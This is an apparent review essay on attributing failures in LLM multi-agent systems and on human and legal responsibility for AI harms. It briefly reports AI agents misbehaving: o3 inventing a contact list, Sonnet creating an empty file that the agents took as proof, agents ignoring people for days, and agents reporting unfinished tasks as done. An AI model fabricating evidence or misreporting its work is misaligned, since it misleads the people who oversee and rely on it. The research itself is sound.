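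This looks like the but-for test, but the result depends heavily on how we adjust the later steps. Zhang and colleagues adjust them "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that makes almost any early slip decisive. If every agent acts correctly from then on, the task usually succeeds, even if the slip was harmless or another agent fixed it two steps later. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lets the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. That is closer to causal responsibility in games, where the other players keep to their strategies. *DCFA* (2026) requires only that the correction *could* reverse the failure.

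These versions can give different results. Suppose the pharmacist fails to flag an unsafe drug on a ward where the nurse ignores every flag. Having the pharmacist flag the drug saves the patient if we also correct the nurse, but not if the nurse ignores the flag as usual.

In practice, people settle such questions by judgement. For their benchmark, Who&When, Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. Software had assembled most of the teams, each to answer a particular question, and people had designed one, Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading and labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. A method's accuracy on Who&When is therefore how often it agrees with these experts. Nobody reran the teams to confirm that correcting the labelled step would have made the run succeed.

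Zhang and colleagues then had language models do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

### Scores in 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then, but they vary widely between sets of logs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compares eight methods on 1,228 failed runs: the 184 from Who&When and 1,044 from a successor, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted the errors deliberately. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a dedicated model and tests it on TracerTraj, a set with automatically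 generated labels.

| Logs | Failed runs | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, in 2025 | 184 | Best of three simple methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, teams assembled by software | 126 | BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, hand-designed team | 58 | BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | 811 | BLADE | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN and MetaGPT | 233 | BLADE | 59.2% and 65.4% | 56.6% and 65.4% |
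| TraceElephant | 220 | Rerunning from suspect steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj | About 2,500 in the full set | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The TraceElephant scores are for a method that had access to the correct answer to the task, whereas BLADE had no access to correct answers. Without the answer, the TraceElephant scores fall to 60.6% and 27.6%.

Inserted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of runs when the errors were inserted, but in only 31.0% of runs by the hand-designed team in Who&When, which is also Magentic-One. The higher score could easily have been inflated by accident, because the team's own progress record revealed the inserted step in 636 of the 811 runs. Guo and colleagues deleted those entries before testing.

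Better models probably account for most of the improvement on Who&When. When the model behind BLADE read each whole log at once, it found the right step in about 77 of the 184 runs, or 42%. The full BLADE method raised this to about 86 runs. Newer models may also have seen some of the labels in training, since these have been public since 2025. The hand-designed subset has only 58 runs, so small differences between methods mean little there. Liao and colleagues report beating the previous best step accuracy on this subset by 3.45 percentage points, which is two runs.

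Training on similar logs also helps. On TracerTraj, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the right agent 54.3% of the time and the right step 32.7%. ASCon, which was trained on such logs, found the right step almost twice as often.

Identifying a failure also depends on what the log contains. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the failure, because the logs contain only what the agents wrote. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their own logs, one method's scores fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the agent and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step. This is again the problem of information sets, because if the log omits what an agent received, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent misread a warning or never got one.

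Early errors are the hardest to find. For Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues report a step accuracy of 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third. The early mistakes are often bad plans, which may look reasonable until a later step that depends on them fails.

### Blaming the source or the checker

TraceElephant and Who&When also use different rules for deciding which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues use the *earliest-error rule*, under which the agent that made the first decisive mistake is responsible. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable, which we call the *missed-recovery rule*. For example, if one agent invents a fact and another is supposed to check facts, the team can still recover until the checker misses the error, so the checker is responsible.

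Suppose the AI system on the basic ward proposes an unsafe drug and the pharmacist lets it through. Under the earliest-error rule, the AI system is responsible, because a safe proposal would have prevented the harm. Under the missed-recovery rule, the pharmacist is responsible, because checking proposals was the pharmacist's job and nobody could stop the drug afterwards.

The formal definitions give fuller answers. If the nurse would have heeded a flag, the AI system and the pharmacist are each causally responsible, but the earliest-error rule leaves out the pharmacist because the pharmacist's error came later. Under the strategic test, the AI system is responsible on its own, and the pharmacist and nurse are responsible as a pair. The missed-recovery rule therefore gives the same result as the strategic test for the pharmacist only if the investigator assumes that the nurse heeds flags.

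In the variant with two kinds of patient, the AI system cannot know which drug is harmful. The result of the earliest-error rule then depends on whether an annotator counts the AI system's proposal as a mistake. The missed-recovery rule still picks out the pharmacist, who could see the danger.

Chen and colleagues also give a formula that defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails. This works on the ward, where the tree lists every continuation. It works badly for language models if "feasible" means anything the model might write, because the last agent could nearly always have ignored the earlier messages and given the right answer. Under that reading, responsibility in almost every run would fall on whoever wrote the final answer, just as it would fall on whoever made the first error under the literal version of the earliest-error rule. Annotators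 avoid this by using their sense of what each agent could reasonably have done, which a formal model would have made explicit.

Under each rule, an agent who contributed to a failure can escape responsibility, which matters to anyone who acts on the result. The earliest-error rule almost never holds a checker responsible for missing someone else's mistake, so a hospital that used it to decide whom to retrain would rarely retrain a pharmacist who checked prescriptions carelessly. The missed-recovery rule shifts responsibility from whoever acted before the checker to the checker. If a vendor added a human reviewer to its product, every unsafe proposal would then count as the reviewer's failure, even if proposals arrived too fast for anyone to read. For repairs, it seems best to record both the original error and the missed check, since they usually need different fixes.

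Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore also not comparable. A method that always found the source of an error would be marked wrong on TraceElephant whenever a checker had missed the error.

### Testing hypotheses about what went wrong

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the error first and then for the agent responsible, which avoids two difficulties. A model that has to name the agent and the type of error together has many combinations to consider, and one that examines a single agent at a time can miss problems that appear only when several agents' messages are read together, such as two agents working from inconsistent figures.

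The method starts with a fixed list of error types and turns each into a hypothesis that names no agent, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements in the trajectory." A language model reads the whole log and decides whether it supports each hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model leaves a hypothesis open when the evidence is weak, or when an error occurred but its effect on the outcome is unclear. For each supported hypothesis, the model then names the responsible agent or agents from those in the log.

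On the ward, a log of the unflagged drug might support both "an agent made an unsafe recommendation" and "an agent approved another agent's work without checking it". The method would then return two pairs, one for the AI system and one for the pharmacist, so nobody would have to choose between the two labelling rules.

Qiao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model for this task. For each training log, they paired the true errors with two kinds of false hypothesis: errors that the log rules out, and errors easily confused with the true ones. They report that the approach improved a range of models, including versions of Qwen, GPT and Gemini, on Who&When and Aegis-Bench.

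The method can find only errors on its list, and it identifies agents and error types but not the steps where the errors occurred. A supported hypothesis is also weaker evidence than a counterfactual test, because it shows that someone made a certain kind of mistake but relies on the model's interpretation of the log to link that mistake to the outcome.

### Auditing the handoffs

BLADE looks at how agents use information they get from each other. In one of its examples, a program correctly finds that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and this mistake reaches the final answer. Tracing the answer back to its source would correctly lead to the program, even though the error came from the agent that misread the program's output.

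BLADE works in three stages, each using Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

1. For each event in the log, Jev estimates which earlier event it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps links with a probability of at least 0.3.
2. For each event, BLADE takes the one or two likeliest sources and has Jev judge how the event used them. An agent may have used a source faithfully, passed on an error that was already there or repaired one. Or it may have committed a *breach*, for instance by misreading the source or adopting a claim without the verification it needed.
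3. Jev reads the task, the complete log and these findings, and picks the decisive step. Every step remains a candidate, including those with no findings against them. The agent that acted at the chosen step is responsible.

BLADE averaged 66.8% accuracy for agents and 57.6% for steps across the five subsets, weighted equally. The same model reading the log all at once averaged 60.3% and 52.0%. The audits seem to explain the improvement. When Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately on four subsets, the links alone gave mixed results, and adding the audit findings raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. Auditing every possible pair of events required many times more audits but was no better on three of those subsets. Analyzing all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90.

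Breaches are much better evidence when the errors are inserted than when failures occur naturally. In the Magentic-One runs of Who&When Pro, which have inserted errors, 59.5% of the agents' decisions with a breach finding were the decisive step, compared with 9.8% of those without one. In the natural failures of Who&When, the figures were 11.9% and 5.2%. So in a real log, most breaches that BLADE flags are not the error the experts chose. An investigator could use them to decide where to look, but a breach is far from enough to show that an agent caused the failure.

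The audit also fits awkwardly with the earliest-error rule that Guo and colleagues use to score it. A pharmacist who approves an unsafe proposal without reading it has clearly committed a breach, but the correct answer under the rule is the AI system, because its error came first. The audit's final stage therefore has to overrule the finding of a breach for the answer to be scored as correct.

Neither method reruns the team. Liao and colleagues include a counterfactual stage, in which a language model only judges whether a repair would have worked. The method with the best results on TraceElephant does rerun the team from suspected steps, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. One successful rerun is weak evidence that the corrected step was decisive, because the team might have succeeded on a second try without the correction. A fair test would compare success rates over many runs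 with and without the correction, which would make "decisive" a matter of degree.

### When there is no single culprit

The Who&When labels and most of the methods tested on them assume that one agent at one step is to blame. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, criticises this assumption because real failures often have several interacting causes. It also warns that researchers may conflate where an error became visible, what triggered it and who should bear responsibility.

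Experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. For MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 logs, three experts independently marked every step that they thought had contributed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would let them start by writing code. When a language model answered several times, its answers covered much of the range of the experts' answers. The paper concludes that the low scores on another benchmark, Who&When, came from that benchmark's assumption of a single right answer and not from a lack of ability in the models.

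That is probably too strong, because the MP-Bench annotators had no guidance on which point of view to take, so some disagreement was to be expected. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a definite rule, and agreement before any discussion was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A clear rule seems to remove part of the disagreement, but it does so by settling in advance whether the source or the checker is to blame, and people could reasonably have chosen the other rule.

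Sometimes no rule of this kind will identify a culprit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives three reasons why investigators may be unable to say which agent caused a failure. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but hard to interpret, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The report calls this last case *diffuse causation*.

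Suppose the AI system proposes a dose at the top of the permitted range, the pharmacist rounds it up to the nearest vial, and the nurse gives it slightly early because the shift is ending. Each step is within the rules, but together they harm the patient. Undoing any one of them would have prevented the harm, so the but-for test identifies all three as causes. But none is a decisive error, because none is a mistake. A program that must pick one step will still pick one, and its output will look just like a correct answer. Users of these tools should at least allow "no single step" as an answer.

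A shared mistake can be nearly as hard to attribute. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which four AI agents with a shared group chat and file system were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. o3 made the earliest error. Sonnet missed an obvious chance to correct it, but so did every agent that ignored the people, and the team could have recovered at any time during those four days. The missed-recovery rule gives no clear answer here, because failure did not become inevitable until time ran out.

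Reid and colleagues conclude that when causation is diffuse, a failure can be attributed only to the participating agents together. They recommend deciding in advance which owner or role is accountable for the system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a decisive agent. The fault may also lie in the team's design, which does not appear as a step in the log. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of more than 1,600 logs that found that poor coordination and poor system design were as harmful as errors by individual models.

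### The person who gave the instructions

The definition of a decisive error treats the user's request as part of the task and does not count the user as an agent, so a method that uses this definition can never find the request at fault. Anyone left out of the description cannot be found responsible, as with the developer who was missing from the ward's tree.

Work on how people and models share decisions helps fill this gap, although it measures contributions to a task, not failures. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Its tool, COTRACE, uses a language model to break the goal of each conversation into small, checkable requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. It then estimates which earlier messages led to each requirement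 and adds up each party's influence. Influence is direct if a party states the requirement, and indirect if their question or draft prompts the other to think of it.

Depending on the type of task, the models accounted for 11% to 26% of the influence on goals. They did 96% to 99% of the execution. They had more influence on specific requirements than on the overall aim, and in data analysis they introduced more requirements than the users did. Someone who sets the aim may therefore leave many of the details to the model, and one of those details can easily be what causes a failure.

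Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played the user. When the simulated user was free to give underspecified instructions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. Similarly, a doctor who asks an AI system for "something for the pain" leaves it to choose the drug, the dose and the timing. If the dose is wrong, the log will show an error by the AI system, and the methods above would not treat the doctor's request as a possible cause.

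People do not seem to have a good sense of this division of labour. Ten participants planned a trip with a chatbot and rated each side's contribution on a five-point scale, before and after seeing COTRACE's analysis of their own conversation. Afterwards, they rated their own part in *carrying out* the work 1.8 points lower on average, and the chatbot's 0.5 points higher. For *shaping the goals*, the average ratings changed little, but individual participants moved their rating of the chatbot's influence up or down by an average of 1.6 points. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new, and one said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

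This was a small study of frequent AI users on a familiar task, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have swayed participants. The scores are a language model's estimates. Each stage was more than 90% accurate when checked by hand, but the researchers say the scores do not measure responsibility.

Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed logs of students using a chatbot for an assignment. Both saw broadly the same pattern of use, but one gave a student 0 and the other left the same student's mark at 100.

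## Using the results to hold people to account

A formal verdict such as "the nurse had a sure way to prevent the harm" is a statement about a model. To conclude that the nurse must answer for the harm, a hospital needs four further premises: that a norm applied to the nurse, that the nurse had a fair chance to comply with it, that the nurse knew enough, and that the nurse is the kind of party that can answer for harm. Formal methods can help check some of these premises, but someone has to supply the norm.

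### From power to answerability

Porter and colleagues distinguish moral *attributability*, which makes it appropriate to ask people for their reasons, from moral *accountability*, which makes it appropriate to blame them or demand an apology. Attributability requires that they helped to cause the outcome, acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Accountability also requires that they fell short of a duty or a standard that others could reasonably expect them to meet. A finding of causal or strategic responsibility is a good reason to ask the nurse what happened, but it is not enough to justify discipline.

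In common-law countries, a claim of negligence requires that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. A causal model addresses the last element, and a contract logic can detect a breach once someone has written down the duty. Having a role in the process is not enough to establish negligence. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation under which responsibility should "always" be attributable to people according to their role in an AI system's life cycle. An AI system can behave unexpectedly and cause harm even when everyone involved did their job properly.

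Models often don't capture whether someone had a fair chance to comply, because every listed action counts as available, however hard it is. Suppose the pharmacist receives sixty proposals an hour and a proper check takes two minutes. The model includes the strategy "check everything and flag the unsafe drugs", but no real pharmacist could follow it. Adding the time limit to the model removes that strategy and may change the verdict. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews other obstacles, including confusion about whether a person or the software has authority, and alert fatigue, in which staff who get too many warnings stop responding to the critical ones. If a nurse ignored a flag, an investigator should therefore find out how many flags the nurse received that day and how many were justified.

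The knowledge premise also needs a standard. Before using a result, a reviewer has to decide what this person should have known.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that the law cannot hold an AI system responsible, because the system lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity, and that none of its users, developers or deployers fully controls what it does.

### The responsibility gap

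A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no human seems to meet the conditions for responsibility because of the part an AI system played. (Some authors also use the term for what is here called a responsibility void, as *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes.)

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the problem with an argument about control. An operating manual gives the operator control over a machine by describing how it will behave. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This way of assigning responsibility fails for a machine that keeps learning after its sale, because neither party can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses an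 important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Requiring a human to check every decision does not always help. Matthias also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to confirm each diagnosis, nobody would need the program.

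A formal model can show where people disagree about the lift. If the manufacturer's options in the model include "do not sell", the manufacturer had a sure way to prevent the delay and there is no gap. Without that option, a manufacturer that built the safest lift available had no sure way to prevent the delay and took no unnecessary risk, so there is a gap. Whether the gap exists therefore depends on whether not selling was a realistic option, which is a judgement about how much society needs such lifts. Matthias adds that a manufacturer who hid the risks might be responsible for selling the lift, but separates this from responsibility for the particular delay. A model can make the same distinction by treating the sale and the delay as different outcomes.

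*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that an AI system either can govern itself by norms or cannot, that current systems cannot, and that all the responsibility therefore stays with designers, deployers and operators. This does not answer Matthias, who never assigned any responsibility to the machine. He claimed that the humans lack control and knowledge, and showing that the machine is not a moral agent gives them neither.

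Other replies narrow the responsibility gap. Porter and colleagues describe one view on which the gap arises only when a system behaves in ways nobody foresaw. Even then, responsibility traces back to the people who chose to take the risk of deploying it. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether they showed as much regard for the people exposed to the risk as those people could reasonably expect. A model can represent this by including the decision to deploy and what the deployer knew about the risks at the time.

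Responsibility can be traced back only if a person or institution that made a relevant choice still exists. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute and that keeps running after its owner is gone. If it starts to cause harm years later, the formal model may contain no such person or institution. The only remedy is to decide in advance who will take over the system or who can switch it off.

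Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that in some teams a gap is unavoidable. They set four requirements for assigning responsibility to individuals:

- Nobody is responsible without having contributed causally.
- Nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could predict.
- At least one agent bears more than a trivial amount.
- The shares add up to the whole.

The theorem applies to teams with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. Once the AI agents act and form beliefs independently enough of their supervisors, no assignment of responsibility can meet all four requirements, and more oversight or auditing does not help unless the agents' autonomy falls. Roughly, each share of responsibility is limited by how well its holder could predict the outcome, so if everyone could predict only a little, the shares are too small to add up to full responsibility.

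The theorem does not apply to the basic ward because the ward has no feedback loop. In teams where it does apply, the easiest requirement to give up is the last, the efficiency axiom behind the Shapley value, because a court can leave part of the responsibility unassigned and still decide who pays. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest holding groups accountable instead, and cite the legal doctrine of joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full damages from any one of several defendants.

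### Meaningful human control

Some people want to prevent responsibility gaps by keeping AI systems under *meaningful human control*. The principle comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it had wide support but no precise definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
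- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

A person can be "in the loop" without having meaningful control, for example if their job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

A system tracks a fact if it would have behaved differently had the fact been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies very accurately, but which researchers found was detecting snow in the background. In a formal model, we can test tracking by changing one fact and comparing the plays. In the ward variant with two kinds of patient, the AI system proposes the same drug for both, so it does not track the kind of patient, which is the fact that matters most. But the tracking condition applies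 to the whole system, including its human operators. If the pharmacist flags every harmful drug and the nurse heeds every flag, whether a patient gets the drug depends on whether it would harm them, so the team tracks harm even though the software does not.

It does not track the need for treatment, because a patient gets no drug when the AI system proposes the wrong one. People can use a model to check both, but they have to decide which reasons count.

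Tracing responsibility often leads back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver who could not have avoided a crash is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots must check beforehand that an aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible. A game tree shows who had the power and information to act at each point, but not what they understood. The developer of the ward's AI system knows that it never receives patients' test results, while the pharmacist may assume that it does. To find out, an investigator would need to look at the training materials and ask the pharmacist.

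*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to review. For example, a research-group leader uses an agent to handle dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she had to approve every reply, so she sets its purposes, limits and priorities in advance and specifies which cases it must refer to her. She then inspects the records and revises the instructions. Baum and colleagues argue that she must answer for what the agent does whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this *strict moral answerability* and claim that it closes the responsibility gap.

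It closes one kind of gap, because someone will always owe the injured person an explanation, but there may still be nobody to blame. A formal model can help establish whether she had the earlier opportunity, for example by checking whether any instructions she could have given would have prevented the harm.

### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

Organisations that insist on having a human in the loop may end up blaming that person for things they could not control. Porter and colleagues discuss two terms for such a person, a *moral crumple zone* if they absorb the blame and a *liability sink* if they absorb the legal liability. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and a court later sentenced the safety driver for endangerment. Nobody else bore liability. Uber settled the family's civil claim out of court, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally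 liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but argue that focusing on the person at the scene can hide earlier failures, such as a poor safety culture or inadequate safeguards in the vehicle.

A formal calculation can do the same. In the variant, the AI system cannot tell which kind of patient it has, so it has no forward-looking share, and the pharmacist and the nurse have 1/2 each. That inability is an assumption of the model, but on a real ward it would result from somebody's decision.

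Suppose the developer decides whether to build an input for test results, and the hospital then decides whether to connect it. If the AI system receives the results, it proposes the harmless drug; otherwise it always proposes drug A. Its behaviour is now a fixed rule, so it is no longer an agent. Before the event, two smallest coalitions can guarantee safety, the developer with the hospital and the pharmacist with the nurse, and all four agents have a share of 1/4. If the AI system then proposes drug A for a patient it harms, and the patient gets it, the strategic shares are:

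| What happened | Developer | Hospital | Pharmacist | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag; developer and hospital left out of the model | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No flag; input built but not connected | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| No flag; no input built | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Flag ignored; developer and hospital left out of the model | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Flag ignored; input built but not connected | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
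| Flag ignored; no input built | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |

Responsibility shares from different models are not strictly comparable, so which coalitions could have prevented the harm matters more than the size of each share. A hospital that left a working input disconnected had a sure way to prevent the harm on its own. The pharmacist could not guarantee prevention alone, because the nurse could have ignored a flag.

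When the pharmacist sees the danger and says nothing, adding the developer and the hospital to the model lowers the pharmacist's share from 1/2 to 1/4 or 1/6 only because more agents divide the same total. This reduction is not a reason to excuse the staff. A share of 2/3 also does not show that the hospital was at fault, since it may have had a good reason not to connect the input.

### How people assign blame

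Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments in which British and American participants rated blame from 0 to 100. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI system an average of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the AI system 47 and the user 87, although they thought that removing either one would have made the losses about equally unlikely.

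The but-for test cannot explain that difference, because both parties pass it. Accounts of blame that include intention explain it better, but people also judged the same conduct differently depending on who did it. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts, the person received a score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that made the same choice. A formula that satisfies the symmetry axiom would give both the same score.

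Adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI system. Splitting the AI system into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans had a similar effect. When the user had only asked for money, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28. The user's Shapley share can also fall when a model counts the AI system as two agents. But participants rated each party separately, so they did not have to lower one rating to raise another.

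These results seem to conflict with Nyilasy and colleagues' study of bank loan teams, in which people held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. This may be because participants in that study did not know who had made the mistake, whereas in the basic hacking story the AI system clearly chose the crime.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied what happens to the share of fault people assign to an AI system when the law does not allow it any. In a preregistered experiment, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories about accidental harm, such as an AI system deleting a company's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI system, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks in both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault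 at least once.

The researchers then told participants that the AI system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. If deployers should answer for their systems, the AI system's share should have gone to the deployer. In 71 of 97 cases (73%), at least some of it went to the victim or the user. Participants often increased everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 cases (27%) the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them. One participant, who had given the AI system 15%, lowered the deployer's share from 40% to 30% and raised the victim's from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%.

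A formula can do this too. For example, removing the AI system from the basic ward raised the nurse's share of responsibility for an ignored flag from 1/2 to 1. The AI system's share can go to the vendor only if the vendor is in the model.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. In 84% of 381 comparisons, the party who met more of these conditions got at least as much of the fault as the party who met fewer. But when two parties met the same conditions, their shares of the fault were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of 287 comparisons. Shuffling the shares at random would have produced 27%. The participants may have been inconsistent, or their yes-or-no answers may not have captured other differences, such as how careless each party was. Both research teams used imagined cases, and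 neither tested the formal rules directly.

### Rules and liability

According to Baum and colleagues, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, in proportion to their risk, autonomy and context. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for unexpected behaviour. If the ward's AI system counted as high-risk, a hospital that never told its pharmacists that the system could not see test results would probably not meet this requirement.

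Nguyen and colleagues report that the EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so victims will not have to prove negligence. No American jurisdiction has such a rule for AI products. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault" in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions. Formal shares of responsibility might be useful evidence in those cases if the court can see the model used to calculate them.

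Small differences in shares can have large legal effects. Under one common American rule, a victim who is 49% at fault can recover 51% of the damages, but a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Under another, a defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay all the damages. If a court adopted the hospital's shares from the table as percentages of fault, a hospital with 2/3 might have to pay everything, while one with 1/4 would pay only a quarter. Liability can also depend on whether the court combines the shares of different parties. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer liable for the full damages.

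Duties can also conflict. Suppose a privacy rule forbids the hospital from sending test results to outside software, while its safety policy requires it to prevent foreseeable drug errors. A model checker can establish whether any strategy satisfies both. If one does, such as letting the pharmacist enter "avoid drug A" without revealing the results, the hospital can't use the conflict as an excuse. If none does, someone has to decide which duty comes first, preferably before an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a priority rule from aviation, under which pilots should normally defer to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency but may override it, for example when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously ignoring their own system.

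### What to record, and who should decide

To apply the formal tests, an investigator of a drug error would need records of:

- which version of the AI system was running, what information it received and what it proposed;
- what each member of staff could see, and when;
- every flag and override, with the workload at the time;
- how staff usually responded to flags, since causal responsibility depends on what they would have done;
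- the rules in force and their order of priority;
- who decided what information the AI system would get, and what alternatives they rejected;
- what happened to the patient, from a source other than the AI system's own reports.

The last item matters because, as Baum and colleagues recount, researchers found in tests that some AI agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Baum and colleagues also require that a person can actually read the records, so a million machine-readable justifications would not be enough. When agents belong to several organisations, none controls them all. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those governed by one organisation, those whose owners share a set of rules, and those on the open internet with no central authority. Owners who share rules can agree on record-keeping before anything goes wrong, but on the open internet an investigator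 may have only one side of the exchange.

Even complete records do not show who accepted responsibility for a decision. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, compares two academic reviewers who submit the same criticism from an AI system. One has checked it and can defend it, while the other cannot explain it. Ye suggests identifying in advance the decisions that someone must be able to explain, endorse and correct. On the ward, approving a drug could be one of them, as long as the pharmacist has time to check it properly. Ye also warns that detailed logging can become surveillance. In a study that Ye discusses, Chinese journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. Hospital staff who expect punishment for every override may likewise work outside the logged system.

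A formula would give the same share to parties who met the same conditions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' jurors often gave them different shares. That is a reason to let a program decide, but a formula is consistent only about what is in the model, and the parties to a dispute may disagree about what the model should include. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want formal methods to help the people who design, monitor and govern AI systems to reason about responsibility. A program could also help a court or a hospital reviewer do this without making the decision. It could calculate the results under several assumptions and flag cases where a reviewer has treated similar conduct differently. The reviewer would then have to give a reason or change the decision, and the person affected could challenge it.

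### Questions for a reviewer

Before acting on any attribution of responsibility, a reviewer should ask:

- Who built the model, and does the verdict change if it includes the developer, the vendor and the hospital's management?
- Did this person have a real choice to make, or do they have a share only because someone else might have failed?
- Which norm did they break, and did another norm require the opposite?
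- Could an ordinary member of staff have complied, with that workload and that many alerts?
- What did they know, and what should they have found out?
- If a person or an AI system lacked information, who decided that they would not have it?
- Who will answer for any share that the calculation gives to an AI system, and why that party?
- Does the verdict stay the same under a different test, or under other plausible assumptions about what colleagues would have done?
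- Will the hospital use the result to get an explanation, fix a fault, compensate the patient or discipline someone, and is this test suitable for that purpose?
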